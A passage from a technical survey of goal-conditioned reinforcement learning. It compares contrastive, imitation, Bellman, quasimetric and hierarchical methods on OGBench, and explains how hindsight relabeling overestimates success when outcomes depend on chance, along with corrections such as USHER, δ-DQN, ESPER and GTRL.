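$$\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,g^+)\big) + \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big)$$

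where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability that the state is a positive. Suppose a candidate $g$ appears among the positives for $(s,a)$ with probability $p(g \mid s,a)$, and among the negatives with probability $p(g)$. As there is one negative for each positive, the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\sigma(f^*) = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}, \quad \text{so} \quad f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

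Because of how step 2 draws the positives, $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the Q-function of the behavior in the recordings. Dividing by $p(g)$ scales every action's $Q$ by the same factor, so the action with the highest score also has the highest $Q$. For example, suppose a goal makes up 1% of all recorded states, 6% of the positives after going left, and 2% of the positives after going right. Then the score is $\log 6 \approx 1.8$ for going left and $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ for going right.

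Choosing the positives already relabels the data, since each positive is a hindsight goal from later in the rollout. HER's future strategy draws goals in much the same way, but it samples all later states equally often, while this method favors nearer ones. Contrastive learning then needs no reward, success test or tolerance. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore suggest that hindsight relabeling is a learning algorithm in its own right, not only an addition to one.

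The main weakness is that the score reflects the average behavior in the recordings. At the fork, the four rollouts give probabilities of 0.066 for left and 0.043 for right, so the robot correctly goes left. If we add one rollout that went left on its way to another goal, only half of the left-hand rollouts reach $g$, the probability for left falls to 0.033, and the robot goes right. Bellman updates would still give left the higher value, because they calculate each action's value as if the robot takes the best action at every later step.

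Contrastive learning also needed careful engineering to work on robots. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) found that a small image network succeeded 81% of the time on a simulated drawer task, while a much larger one succeeded 28% of the time, probably because it overfitted. Starting the last layer with extremely small weights raised success from 33% to 82%. With these and other changes, the method beat all the alternatives on four of five simulated manipulation tasks. It also learned to control a real robot arm from recordings, with a single image as the goal.

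### Imitating the actions that reached each goal

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which trains a policy by imitation, without values or scores. The agent collects rollouts with its current policy. For every state $s_t$ and every later state $s_{t+h}$ in the same rollout, GCSL treats the recorded action $a_t$ as a correct action for reaching $s_{t+h}$ from $s_t$ in $h$ steps. It then trains the policy to make these actions more likely, and the agent collects new rollouts.

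At the fork, the recordings contain one example of going left to reach $g$ and three of going right. If the policy goes left with probability $x$ and doesn't receive $h$ as an input, training maximizes $\log x + 3\log(1-x)$, which gives $x = 1/4$. The robot therefore takes the 9-step route three times out of four and needs 8 steps on average. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because about a quarter of the new rollouts also go left, so the next round of training again gives $x = 1/4$.

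If the policy takes the number of steps left, $h$, as an input, a robot with 5 steps left would go left, because only that route is short enough. With 9 steps left, both routes can be correct, because a robot that arrives early can wait at the goal. The designer would have to know that 5 steps are enough before asking for the shorter route.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that their objective, the probability of being at the goal when the attempt ends, gives no incentive to take the shortest path. It favors a safe route over a shorter, riskier one. They prove that imitation raises a lower bound on this probability, but the bound includes a penalty of $4T(T-1)\alpha^2$, where $T$ is the length of the attempt and $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With $T = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.98. Since a probability is at most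 1, the bound is weak unless the policy changes very little between rounds. The policy can also learn wrong actions from an attempt that succeeded by luck.

Imitation is simpler than learning values. It has no chain of estimates that can become unstable, and Ghosh and colleagues found it less sensitive to hyperparameters than methods that learn values.

### Adding imitation to value learning

A value function can correct the detour while imitation keeps training steady. *GCHR* trains a policy to maximize a sum of three terms:

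$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a,g)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{prior}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

The value term favors actions with high Q-values. The imitation term makes recorded actions more likely for the hindsight goals $g'$ they led to. The last term penalizes differences between the policy and a prior. This prior is a mixture of the actions that a slightly older copy of the policy would take for other goals achieved in the same rollout.

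At the fork, the best policy under the value and imitation terms depends on the weight $\alpha$. It goes left 30% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, hardly more than with imitation alone, and 84% of the time with $\alpha = 0.05$.

The prior helps when no recorded rollout went from the current state to the commanded goal. There are then no actions to imitate, but the prior still suggests actions that lead to other goals. *GCHR* proves that the prior covers at least as many actions as imitation does, but those actions aren't necessarily good. The method also assumes that all states that satisfy a goal are about equally well placed to reach other goals. This assumption fails when a ball reaches a waypoint too fast to turn, or when a humanoid arrives off balance. On navigation and manipulation tasks, the method needed substantially less experience than earlier methods that combine HER with imitation.

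### Reaching goals beyond any single rollout

Suppose one rollout goes from A to W in 40 steps, and another goes from W to G in 50. No rollout goes from A to G, but an agent could get there by joining the two. Researchers call this *stitching*.

Suppose one rollout goes from A to W and a second goes from W to G. Imitation then has no example of an action at A for goal G, and contrastive learning never uses G as a positive example for an action at A. Both methods can learn to reach G from A only if their networks generalize well enough. Bellman updates can combine the two rollouts directly. When the program relabels the first rollout's step into W with goal G, the update target includes the value of W for goal G, which the agent learned from the second rollout.

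This requires pairing a transition from one rollout with a goal from another. HER's future strategy never creates such pairs, but adding some random goals does.

### One-way distances

Let $d^*(s,g)$ be the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$, the measure that makes a good distance reward. If outcomes don't depend on chance, it obeys the *triangle inequality*:

$$d^*(s,g) \le d^*(s,w) + d^*(w,g)$$

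Going through $w$ is one way to reach $g$, so the shortest route can't be longer than the route through $w$. In the example, G is at most 90 steps from A.

Unlike distance on a map, the number of steps can depend on the direction. A robot may drop off a ledge in 1 step but need 20 to climb back. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, build such one-way distances into the network. They prove that with the step penalty, $-Q^*$ obeys the triangle inequality, and they write it as the sum of two parts:

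$$d(x,y) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert + \max_i \big(\max(h_i(x) - h_i(y),\, 0)\big)$$

The functions $\phi$ and $h$ are learned. Only the second part of the distance can differ between directions. For the ledge, if the first part is 1 and there is a single $h$ that is 19 at the bottom and 0 at the top, the distance is 20 going up and 1 going down. The network's distances always obey the triangle inequality, so if the two shorter distances are right, its distance from A to G can't exceed 90 steps. Combined with DDPG and HER, this design needed less experience than other network designs on 12 standard tasks.

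### Building long routes from short ones

The inequality can also replace the Bellman update. If a goal $n$ steps away has a value of $\gamma^n$, adding distances means multiplying values:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\, V(w,g)$$

(The arrival reward gives $\gamma^{n-1}$, which differs only by a constant factor.) This update can double the length of the routes the agent has values for. A 1,024-step route then takes 10 doublings instead of about a thousand one-step updates.

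Taking the maximum over all possible midpoints picks out overestimates. Earlier methods that used this update scored close to 0 on the long tasks. *Transitive RL* restricts $w$ to states that the recorded agent passed through between $s$ and $g$, and replaces the maximum with a lopsided average like the one in GCIQL. Drawing midpoints from other rollouts made the results substantially worse. With the restriction, success was 79% in the humanoid maze and 97% and 51% on the two button puzzles. The method matched the results of the best $n$ on each task without tuning $n$.

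But it trains on segments of all lengths in no particular order, so it may build a long estimate from short ones that are still wrong. DCRL, the method in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026), trains on the shortest segments first. It repeatedly cuts a recorded segment in half until only single steps remain, then trains on the single steps, the pairs of steps, and so on up to the whole segment. At each level it multiplies the values of the two halves and takes no maximum.

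This gives the length of recorded routes, including detours. At the same time, DCRL runs multi-step updates with goals from other rollouts. These updates find shortcuts and connect rollouts. If a route takes 3,000 steps and each multi-step update covers 50, ordinary multi-step learning needs a chain of 59 estimates, while the halving method needs a chain of 6.

On ten standard OGBench tasks, average success fell from 68% to 39% without the repeated halving and to 45% without the multi-step updates. In the humanoid maze, training on long segments before short ones reduced success from 93% to 18%. Cutting at a random point instead of the middle made almost no difference.

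### Subgoals

Even with accurate values, a distant goal gives little guidance about the next action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 300 steps away has a value of about 0.049. Moving one step closer or further changes this by only 0.0005, which a network's errors can easily hide. It is much easier to distinguish being 25 steps closer from being 25 steps further, because the values are 0.063 and 0.038.

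Hierarchical methods learn a high-level policy that picks a subgoal some distance ahead and a low-level policy that chooses actions to reach it. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) extracts both from a single value function. Its high-level policy compares states that are far apart, while its low-level policy only has to reach nearby goals.

### Which approach leads on OGBench

Park and colleagues published reference results for OGBench with one or two methods for each approach. The table shows GCIQL as an example of Bellman updates and quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) as an example of one-way distances. Each number is the average success rate over five goals.

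| Task | Imitation | Bellman (GCIQL) | One-way distance (QRL) | Contrastive | Subgoals (HIQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 1% | 0% | 68% | 27% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0% | 0% | 14% | 16% | 65% |
| The same, from images | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47% | 6% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 8% | 27% | 21% | 60% | 89% |
| Moving one cube | 6% | 68% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Nine-button puzzle | 2% | 95% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
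| Drawer, window and cube | 5% | 51% | 5% | 19% | 38% |

Methods that use subgoals do best for walking robots in mazes, and those that use Bellman updates do best for robot arms. Learning one-way distances works best when the agent is a simple point, but not when it also has to control a body. Contrastive learning does best in the large image-based maze. Imitation rarely does best, although it had the highest score, 24%, on a ball-dribbling task with short recordings.

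Some versions of the mazes directly test whether a method can join rollouts, because no recorded rollout is longer than four cells. In the large maze with the four-legged robot, switching from long to short recordings reduced the success rate of contrastive learning from 83% to 11% and that of imitation from 24% to 3%. HIQL fell less, from 91% to 67%. QRL fell from 75% to 18% with this robot but stayed at about 85% with a point in the same maze. The triangle inequality can therefore help to join rollouts, but only if the network learns the short distances well.

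The ranking changes on the longest tasks, where the methods train on much larger recordings of up to a billion steps. Jeon and Lee report these success rates, with SHARSA as the strongest method that uses subgoals:

| Task | One-step Bellman | Multi-step Bellman | Contrastive | Subgoals (SHARSA) | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3% | 78% | 62% | 42% | 79% | 93% |
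| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 92% | 1% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 53% | 0% | 55% | 51% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 20% | 21% | 22% | 74% | 0% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 11% | 49% | 17% | 55% | 45% | 64% |

DCRL has the best average, but methods that use subgoals still do better on the cube tasks. Jeon and Lee note that these tasks take fewer steps than the humanoid maze, so length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard. Their method assumes that outcomes don't depend on chance, and the number of steps per update has to suit the task. On another benchmark, where a robot arm has to finish four jobs in a row, it completed all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best method with subgoals.

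### Learning from sequences of actions

A single action often reveals little about where a robot is heading, especially if the recordings contain random movements. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three consecutive actions instead of one as input to the contrastive score. The policy also outputs three actions, and by default the robot carries out all of them before the policy chooses again.

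Across 18 OGBench tasks with robot arms, this raised success by 31.7% relative to ordinary contrastive learning. For agents that collect their own data, it raised success by 93.1% across 11 tasks. Sequences of three or five actions worked best on those tasks.

The offline gains came mostly from noisy recordings and from the drawer-and-window task:

| Tasks (average) | Contrastive | With action sequences | GCIQL |
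|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| Cubes, noisy recordings | 24% | 26% | 31% |
| Button puzzles | 29% | 28% | 37% |
| Button puzzles, noisy recordings | 9% | 34% | 40% |
| Drawer, window and cube | 24% | 44% | 38% |

GCIQL, whose figures come from the original OGBench results, still does better on the puzzles and the noisy cube recordings. How the policy learns from the scores may matter even more than the sequences. Korniak and colleagues trained a more flexible policy network, and their ordinary contrastive agent succeeded 74% of the time with one cube, compared with 19% in the OGBench results. A low success rate for contrastive learning on a robot-arm task may therefore reflect a weak policy network and not only bad value estimates.

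### Very deep networks

Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers (*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, 2025). The agents explored for themselves, without rewards or demonstrations. The team used software from *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024), which runs a 10-million-step experiment in about 10 minutes on one graphics processor.

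Increasing network depth from 4 layers to 64 multiplied the time agents spent near the goal by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in some long mazes, and by more than 50 on humanoid tasks. The largest multiples are partly due to a low starting point. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps, so a 50-fold increase is possible only if the 4-layer agent spent at most 20 steps near the goal.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in a U-shaped maze. Deeper networks also estimated distances better. In another maze, a network with 4 layers gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even if they were behind a wall, while the values from a network with 64 layers followed the shape of the maze.

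Deeper networks also helped agents combine short routes. Wang and colleagues trained agents only on goals up to 3 units away, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away around a wall. Agents with 4-layer networks reached only the easiest goal, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest.

One experiment separated the effect of network depth on learning from its effect on exploration by training a deep and a shallow network on data collected by a third agent. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the third agent also used a deep network. Both did badly when that agent used a shallow network, because its data covered too little of the environment.

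The deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods, including Bellman-based agents with HER, on eight of ten tasks. The Bellman-based agents gained nothing from going beyond 4 layers. Deep contrastive learning therefore has the strongest results of the three approaches for agents that can collect plenty of their own data in simulation. The benefit of extra depth didn't carry over to preliminary tests on OGBench, where agents learn from fixed recordings and contrastive agents with 4 layers often did best.

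## The error relabeling makes when outcomes depend on chance

Suppose a robot has two routes to the far side of a yard. The short route takes 4 unrewarded steps before the step that arrives, but it crosses mud that permanently stops the robot 75% of the time. The long route takes 12 unrewarded steps before arrival and always works. With the arrival reward and $\gamma = 0.98$, the short route is worth $0.25 \times 0.98^4 = 0.23$ and the long one $0.98^{12} = 0.78$, so the robot should take the long one.

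Relabeling can reverse this. A rollout that ended in the mud gets the mud as its hindsight goal, and only the rollouts that made it across get the far side. The crossing therefore works every time in the relabeled examples for the far side. A robot that learns only from these examples values the short route at 0.92 and takes it. This overestimate is called *hindsight bias*, after people's tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975.

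HER also keeps some commanded goals, and those records include the failures. Suppose 100 rollouts enter the mud and 25 get across. The program makes four relabeled copies of each crossing, with the rollout's final state as the goal. This adds 100 successful examples for the far side, wherever the robots were heading. A failure counts against the far side only if the robot was on its way there:

| Rollouts with the far side as commanded goal | Share of examples that get across | Estimated value of the short route |
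|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 100% | 0.92 |
| 10 of 100 | 93% | 0.86 |
| 50 of 100 | 75% | 0.69 |
| 100 of 100 | 62.5% | 0.58 |

All four estimates are well above the true value of 0.23, but the robot makes the wrong choice only when the estimate exceeds 0.78. This happens if fewer than about a quarter of the rollouts had the far side as their commanded goal. Keeping commanded goals therefore helps least when there are many possible goals, because the agent rarely receives any particular one.

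*USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the error in a small grid with a risky area that stops the robot 75% of the time. HER learned to take the short, risky path, even though one in nine of its updates kept the commanded goal. Ordinary Q-learning took the safe path and succeeded more often.

### How the hindsight goal changes the odds

Schramm and colleagues give a general formula for the bias. In simplified notation, it is an application of Bayes' rule:

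$$p(s' \mid s, a, g) = \frac{p(g \mid s')}{p(g \mid s, a)}\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $p(g \mid s')$ is the chance that the program will pick $g$ as the hindsight goal if the action leads to $s'$, and $p(g \mid s, a)$ is the same chance before the outcome is known. Both also depend on the goal given to the policy and on how many steps remain.

A robot that gets across the mud always receives the far side as its hindsight goal, so $p(g \mid s') = 1$. Before the crossing, the chance that it will receive this goal is 0.25. The ratio is $1/0.25 = 4$, which raises the apparent chance of getting across from 25% to 100%. The ratio for a robot that gets stuck is 0, so that outcome disappears from the examples relabeled with this goal.

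Each of the other steps on the route has only one possible outcome, so its ratio is 1 and relabeling doesn't distort it directly. But Bellman updates carry the error at the mud back to the start.

### The freeze action

Blier and Ollivier construct an extreme case by adding one action to any environment with a finite number of states. The action moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there forever. HER then relabels the rollout with that state as the goal, so the action looks like a good way to reach it.

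Suppose there are 100 states and the agent gets the occupancy reward, with $\gamma = 0.98$. Freezing has a 1% chance of landing the agent on the goal and keeping it there, which is worth 50, so the true value of freezing is 0.5. If 80% of the training examples are relabeled and the agent explores in the same way for every goal, freezing seems to work $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 80.2\%$ of the time, for a value of about 40. Walking to a goal after 20 unrewarded steps and staying there is worth only 33, so the agent chooses to freeze.

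Blier and Ollivier prove that HER always overestimates the value of the freeze action. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose it, since a nearby goal can still be worth walking to. In their experiment, the agent moved through a four-dimensional space whose opposite edges join. Ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning succeeded there, but HER learned to choose the freeze action every time.

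### Why HER is unbiased in deterministic environments

Blier and Ollivier also prove that HER is unbiased when outcomes don't depend on chance. Three conditions have to hold:

- Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The exploration policy sometimes tries every action.

Under these conditions, $s$ and $a$ already determine $s'$, so knowing the hindsight goal doesn't change the probability of $s'$. Relabeling affects how often the agent trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but not the average target for that combination. With a finite number of states and a table of values, the correct estimates are the only ones that the updates leave unchanged on average.

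This explains how HER could do so well on the simulated robot-arm tasks, whose physics is deterministic. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the right values, or learn them quickly.

### Unbiased updates with higher variance

For environments with chance, Blier and Ollivier propose δ-DQN, which learns the density version of the Q-function. With a table of values $q$ and a learning rate $\eta$, it makes two changes after each transition:

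1. Add $\eta$ to $q(s, a, \varphi(s))$, the estimate for the goal that the current state achieves.
2. Draw a goal $g$ at random, without looking at the rollout, and move $q(s, a, g)$ towards $\gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a', g)$.

The first change supplies the reward without requiring the agent to reach a commanded goal. The second passes values from one state to the next. Because the choice of $g$ doesn't depend on $s'$, lucky and unlucky outcomes appear in their true proportions.

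Avoiding this error increases variance. HER trains on goals that the agent is about to reach, whereas most random goals have little to do with the current transition, so useful values spread slowly. The network must also accurately output very large numbers near the goal and small ones elsewhere.

δ-DQN learned the task with the freeze action and a simple reaching task for a robot arm. It failed to learn pushing, which HER learned easily, even though the arm often pushed the cube by accident. In spaces of more than 15 dimensions it also failed, while HER could still learn. Random movement was part of the space without the freeze action too, and there HER learned fastest of all. Some randomness is therefore compatible with HER working well.

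### USHER: separating two roles of the goal

Schramm and colleagues wanted to keep HER's useful goals and correct the odds. In their method, USHER, the Q-function takes two goals. The policy pursues $g_\pi$, while the reward is for reaching $g_r$:

$$Q(s, a, g_r, g_\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{g_r} + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s', g_\pi), g_r, g_\pi) \right]$$

The program relabels only $g_r$, so the policy's behavior no longer changes with the relabeled goal, which makes it possible to calculate the bias. A second output of the network learns how likely the program is to pick each $g_r$ as a hindsight goal when the policy pursues $g_\pi$.

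The obvious correction is to weight each example by the inverse of the ratio, which would give a successful crossing a weight of 0.25. But no hindsight example for the far side contains a robot stuck in the mud, so there are no failures to give more weight to. USHER therefore mixes in a fraction $\alpha$ of random goals, which the program chooses without regard to the outcome. The weight becomes

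$$W = \frac{p(g_r \mid s, a)}{\alpha\, p(g_r \mid s, a) + (1-\alpha)\, p(g_r \mid s')}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this restores the true odds at the mud:

| Outcome | Share of mixed examples | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 62.5% | 0.4 | 25% |
| Gets stuck | 37.5% | 2 | 75% |

Large weights make training noisy, so USHER clips them to the range from $1/(1+c)$ to $1+c$. In this example, the apparent chance of getting across is 29% with $c = 1$, close to the true 25%. With $c = 0.3$, it is about 50%.

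The published settings make it hard to tell how much the weights contribute. The main text gives $\alpha = 0.01$ for the Q-function and reports the best performance with $c$ at about 0.3. In the mud example, those settings would leave the apparent chance at 99%. The appendix lists $\alpha = 0.1$ and a clipping value of 100, which would allow a full correction.

Separating the goals may account for some of the benefit by itself. The agent chooses actions using only estimates in which $g_r$ and $g_\pi$ are the same. If goals are continuous, a hindsight goal almost never equals the commanded one exactly, so those estimates come from commanded goals and reflect the correct probabilities. They can still be biased, because what a network learns about one goal affects its estimates for similar goals.

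### What USHER changed in practice

Schramm and colleagues tested USHER on tasks with different kinds of chance. In a driving task, the car had to pass a traffic light that started on a random color. HER learned to run the red light, while USHER waited for it to change. When the researchers added random noise to a car's steering and speed commands, HER did well at low noise but overestimated its chances more as the noise increased, while USHER was affected much less.

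Another simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind. USHER succeeded in 75% of attempts and HER in 55%. The wind stayed the same throughout each attempt, which breaks USHER's assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. USHER underestimated its returns on this task but still chose better actions than HER.

In a navigation task, an obstacle sometimes blocked the shorter path. The robot trained with HER kept driving into it, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and then went around. In simulation, USHER succeeded nearly 100% of the time and HER about 50%. On a physical robot, USHER succeeded 6 times out of 10 and HER 4 times out of 10. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in USHER's favor would occur by chance about one time in three, so the physical robot results are weak evidence.

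USHER matched HER on deterministic reaching, pushing and sliding tasks. It needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, but running the simulator usually took most of the training time.

### Disputed corrections

An earlier paper, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), explains the bias differently. Lanka and Wu point out that relabeling assumes the policy would have chosen the same actions for the hindsight goal, when it probably wouldn't have. To correct for this, they make rewards larger for hindsight goals than for commanded ones. With the step penalty, for example, a step short of a hindsight goal might get a reward of -0.5 instead of -1. This pushes the policy towards the recorded actions, making it more like the policy that relabeling assumes.

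That mismatch doesn't by itself bias Q-learning, because it is an off-policy method. Larger hindsight rewards also don't restore the missing failures, and in the mud example they would further raise the value of the successful crossings. ARCHER learned faster than HER on two simulated tasks, moving an arm to a target and flicking a spinner. Those tasks used ordinary simulated physics, so the results are evidence about learning speed, not about correcting for chance.

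Bai and colleagues published another method, Bias-Corrected HER, in 2021. It calculates importance weights by assuming that the next state doesn't depend on the goal, that is, $p(s' \mid s, a, g) = p(s' \mid s, a)$. Schramm and colleagues argue that the derivation is wrong, and the mud example supports them. The assumption holds for a commanded goal, but not for a hindsight goal, which the program picks after the outcome occurs.

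### The separate bias of multi-step updates

Multi-step updates can be wrong even when outcomes don't depend on chance, because they include rewards from the recorded agent's later actions, which can be worse than the current policy's. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied this bias in deterministic environments to keep hindsight bias out of their results.

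They divide it into two parts. *Shooting bias* builds up on the way to the goal, for example when the recorded agent took a detour. *Shifting bias* builds up at the goal itself, in tasks where the agent has to stay there. Suppose the agent is at the goal and could stay, so the true value under the step penalty is 0. If the recorded agent stayed for one step and then drifted away for two, the three recorded rewards are 0, −1 and −1. Their discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.98$ is −1.94, before counting any later penalties. The estimated value of being at the goal is then too low, and so is the value of every state that leads there.

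When recorded actions are better than the current policy's, a multi-step update can also help the agent improve sooner. Wu and Chen therefore give more weight to high targets and end the recorded sequence at the goal. Their method remained effective with ten-step updates.

Favoring high targets is riskier when outcomes depend on chance, because a high target may reflect luck. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that the lopsided average in some offline methods has the same problem. If a method applies this average directly to outcomes and penalizes low estimates nine times as heavily as high ones, it rates a 25% chance of success as 75%. Relabeling doesn't cause this error, so correcting the hindsight goals won't remove it.

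Replaying surprising transitions more often can also distort how often each outcome appears in training. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 once in 100 tries and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. If the program picks transitions in proportion to their errors without correcting for this, its estimate of the average settles at about 9. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, propose using the errors to pick a state and action, then picking evenly among the outcomes recorded for that pair. With learned groups of similar states, this reduced the harm from rare, extreme rewards in four of five small video games.

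### When imitation copies luck

An agent that imitates successful rollouts has a related problem, because some of those rollouts succeeded by luck. Suppose 90% of the recorded rollouts to the far side of the yard took the muddy route. Only a quarter of those succeeded, but these successes make up 69% of the total. Even with more recordings of the same kind, an agent that imitates the successes enters the mud 69% of the time and reaches the far side in only 48% of attempts.

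*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies this error in agents that imitate recorded actions given a desired total reward. In its simplest example, the agent chooses once among three actions, and the recordings contain each equally often. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One of the two gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. This gamble accounts for a third of the recordings with a reward of 1, so an agent asked for a reward of 1 chooses it a third of the time. The agent's average reward is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2.5 = -0.17$.

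They prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an agent trained by such imitation can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that a rollout achieved the goal doesn't change the probabilities of its transitions. In the formula from *USHER*, this means the ratio is always 1.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the requested outcome with one that doesn't depend on luck. It works in three stages:

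1. Group the rollouts so that knowing a rollout's group doesn't help a model predict what the environment will do next.
2. Calculate the average reward in each group.
3. Train the agent to imitate actions given the current state and this average.

In the gambling example, each group can contain the rollouts that took the same action. The group for the gamble then has an average return of −2.5, so an agent asked for a return of 1 takes the safe action.

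Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer, a widely used method that imitates actions for a requested reward, and conservative Q-learning, which learns values offline. The best possible average reward is 1 on each task:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, with a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
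| Simplified 2048 puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For Connect Four, the study's text gives Decision Transformer a maximum of only 0.2, so the size of that gap is uncertain. ESPER depends on a good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings. The experiments used total rewards as goals, so they don't establish how well ESPER works for reaching places or arranging objects.

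Small amounts of chance are less of a problem. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that repeated rounds of imitation produce a nearly optimal policy if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For many rounds, the proof requires either extra conditions or a version of the method that always keeps some random actions. When the environment is further from deterministic, a tiny change in its probabilities can abruptly change how often the policy reaches its goals. The analysis assumes a finite number of states and leaves out errors from neural networks and limited data.

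### Corrections for long offline tasks

*Transitive RL*, which builds long routes from shorter ones, assumes the agent can reliably repeat every recorded transition. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) prove in *GTRL* that this makes the basic update of *Transitive RL* converge to the value of the luckiest possible route. In their example, a teleporter sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten from B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the update gives the starting state a value of $\gamma^2 = 0.980$, as if the goal were always two steps away. The true value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{11} = 0.938$.

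Their method, GTRL, draws half of its training goals at random from all the recordings. For these it uses one-step Bellman updates, which average over the possible outcomes. It weights the hindsight goals by

$$h = \frac{Q(s, a, g)}{\gamma\, V(s', g)}$$

The weight compares the action's average prospects of reaching the goal with the prospects after what actually happened. In the teleporter example, it is 0.96 after landing at A and 1.05 after landing at B. If outcomes don't depend on chance, it is 1. Calculating the weight takes only one extra pass through the network, but the result depends on the network's own estimates. If the network already estimates that the muddy route always works, the weight for a successful crossing is 1 and corrects nothing, so the random goals are needed to reveal the failures.

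Chowdhury and colleagues tested GTRL on OGBench, including mazes where a teleporter sends the agent to one of three places, one of which is a dead end. The average success rates were:

| Tasks | Transitive RL | GTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Four with teleporters | 32.5% | 42.2% |
| Five with short recordings to join | 9.8% | 35.2% |
| Ten standard deterministic tasks | 55.2% | 72.7% |

GTRL's largest gains were on deterministic tasks, where there is no hindsight bias to correct. Removing the random goals reduced success by up to 60.6 percentage points on deterministic tasks and 20.1 on tasks with chance. Removing the weights also lowered performance on tasks with chance, but the random goals probably account for most of the improvement. GTRL is still somewhat optimistic because, for hindsight goals, it takes the larger of two targets and uses an asymmetric average.

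Planning ahead doesn't remove the problem either, since a recorded future state may be one that the agent reached by luck and can't choose to reach again. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that raised the success rate of hierarchical implicit Q-learning in a medium maze from 32% to 60%. In a maze with teleporters, the planner scored 21%, compared with 27% for the older method. That difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but the planner no longer had an advantage.

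### When a correction is worth using

In a simulator, a designer can save a state, repeat the same action from it many times and compare the results. If the next state is always the same, there is no hindsight bias to correct. On a physical robot, the designer can compare recorded transitions that started with nearly the same state and action. Outcomes can also appear random because of something the agent can't observe, such as the wind in the throwing task.

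Variation in the next state matters only if it affects which goals the agent can still reach, or how soon. A wheel that slips a few millimeters usually makes little difference, but getting stuck in the mud affects nearly every goal. Even then, the bias leads to a worse choice only if the agent has a better option. If the safe route took 100 unrewarded steps, its value would be only 0.13, and the robot should risk the mud. Correcting the bias would improve the value estimate without changing the robot's choice.

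Schramm and colleagues compare the estimated value at the start with the average discounted reward the agent then collects. In the yard, an estimate of 0.92 against an average of 0.23 would be a clear warning. But Q-learning can overestimate values for reasons other than hindsight bias, so training a second agent with more random goals and fewer hindsight goals helps identify the cause. If the second agent's estimates are closer to the rewards it collects, and it chooses safer routes, hindsight bias is a likely cause of the first agent's overestimates. Changing the mix of goals is also the easiest correction to try before adding weights or a second goal input.

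A designer can measure how much chance a method can handle by varying only the task's randomness. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with five versions of one maze, which have from zero to four teleporters. Each teleporter sends the agent to one of three exits at random. If a correction helps just as much in the maze without teleporters, its benefit probably comes from something other than handling chance.

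## Relabeling when goals are written in language

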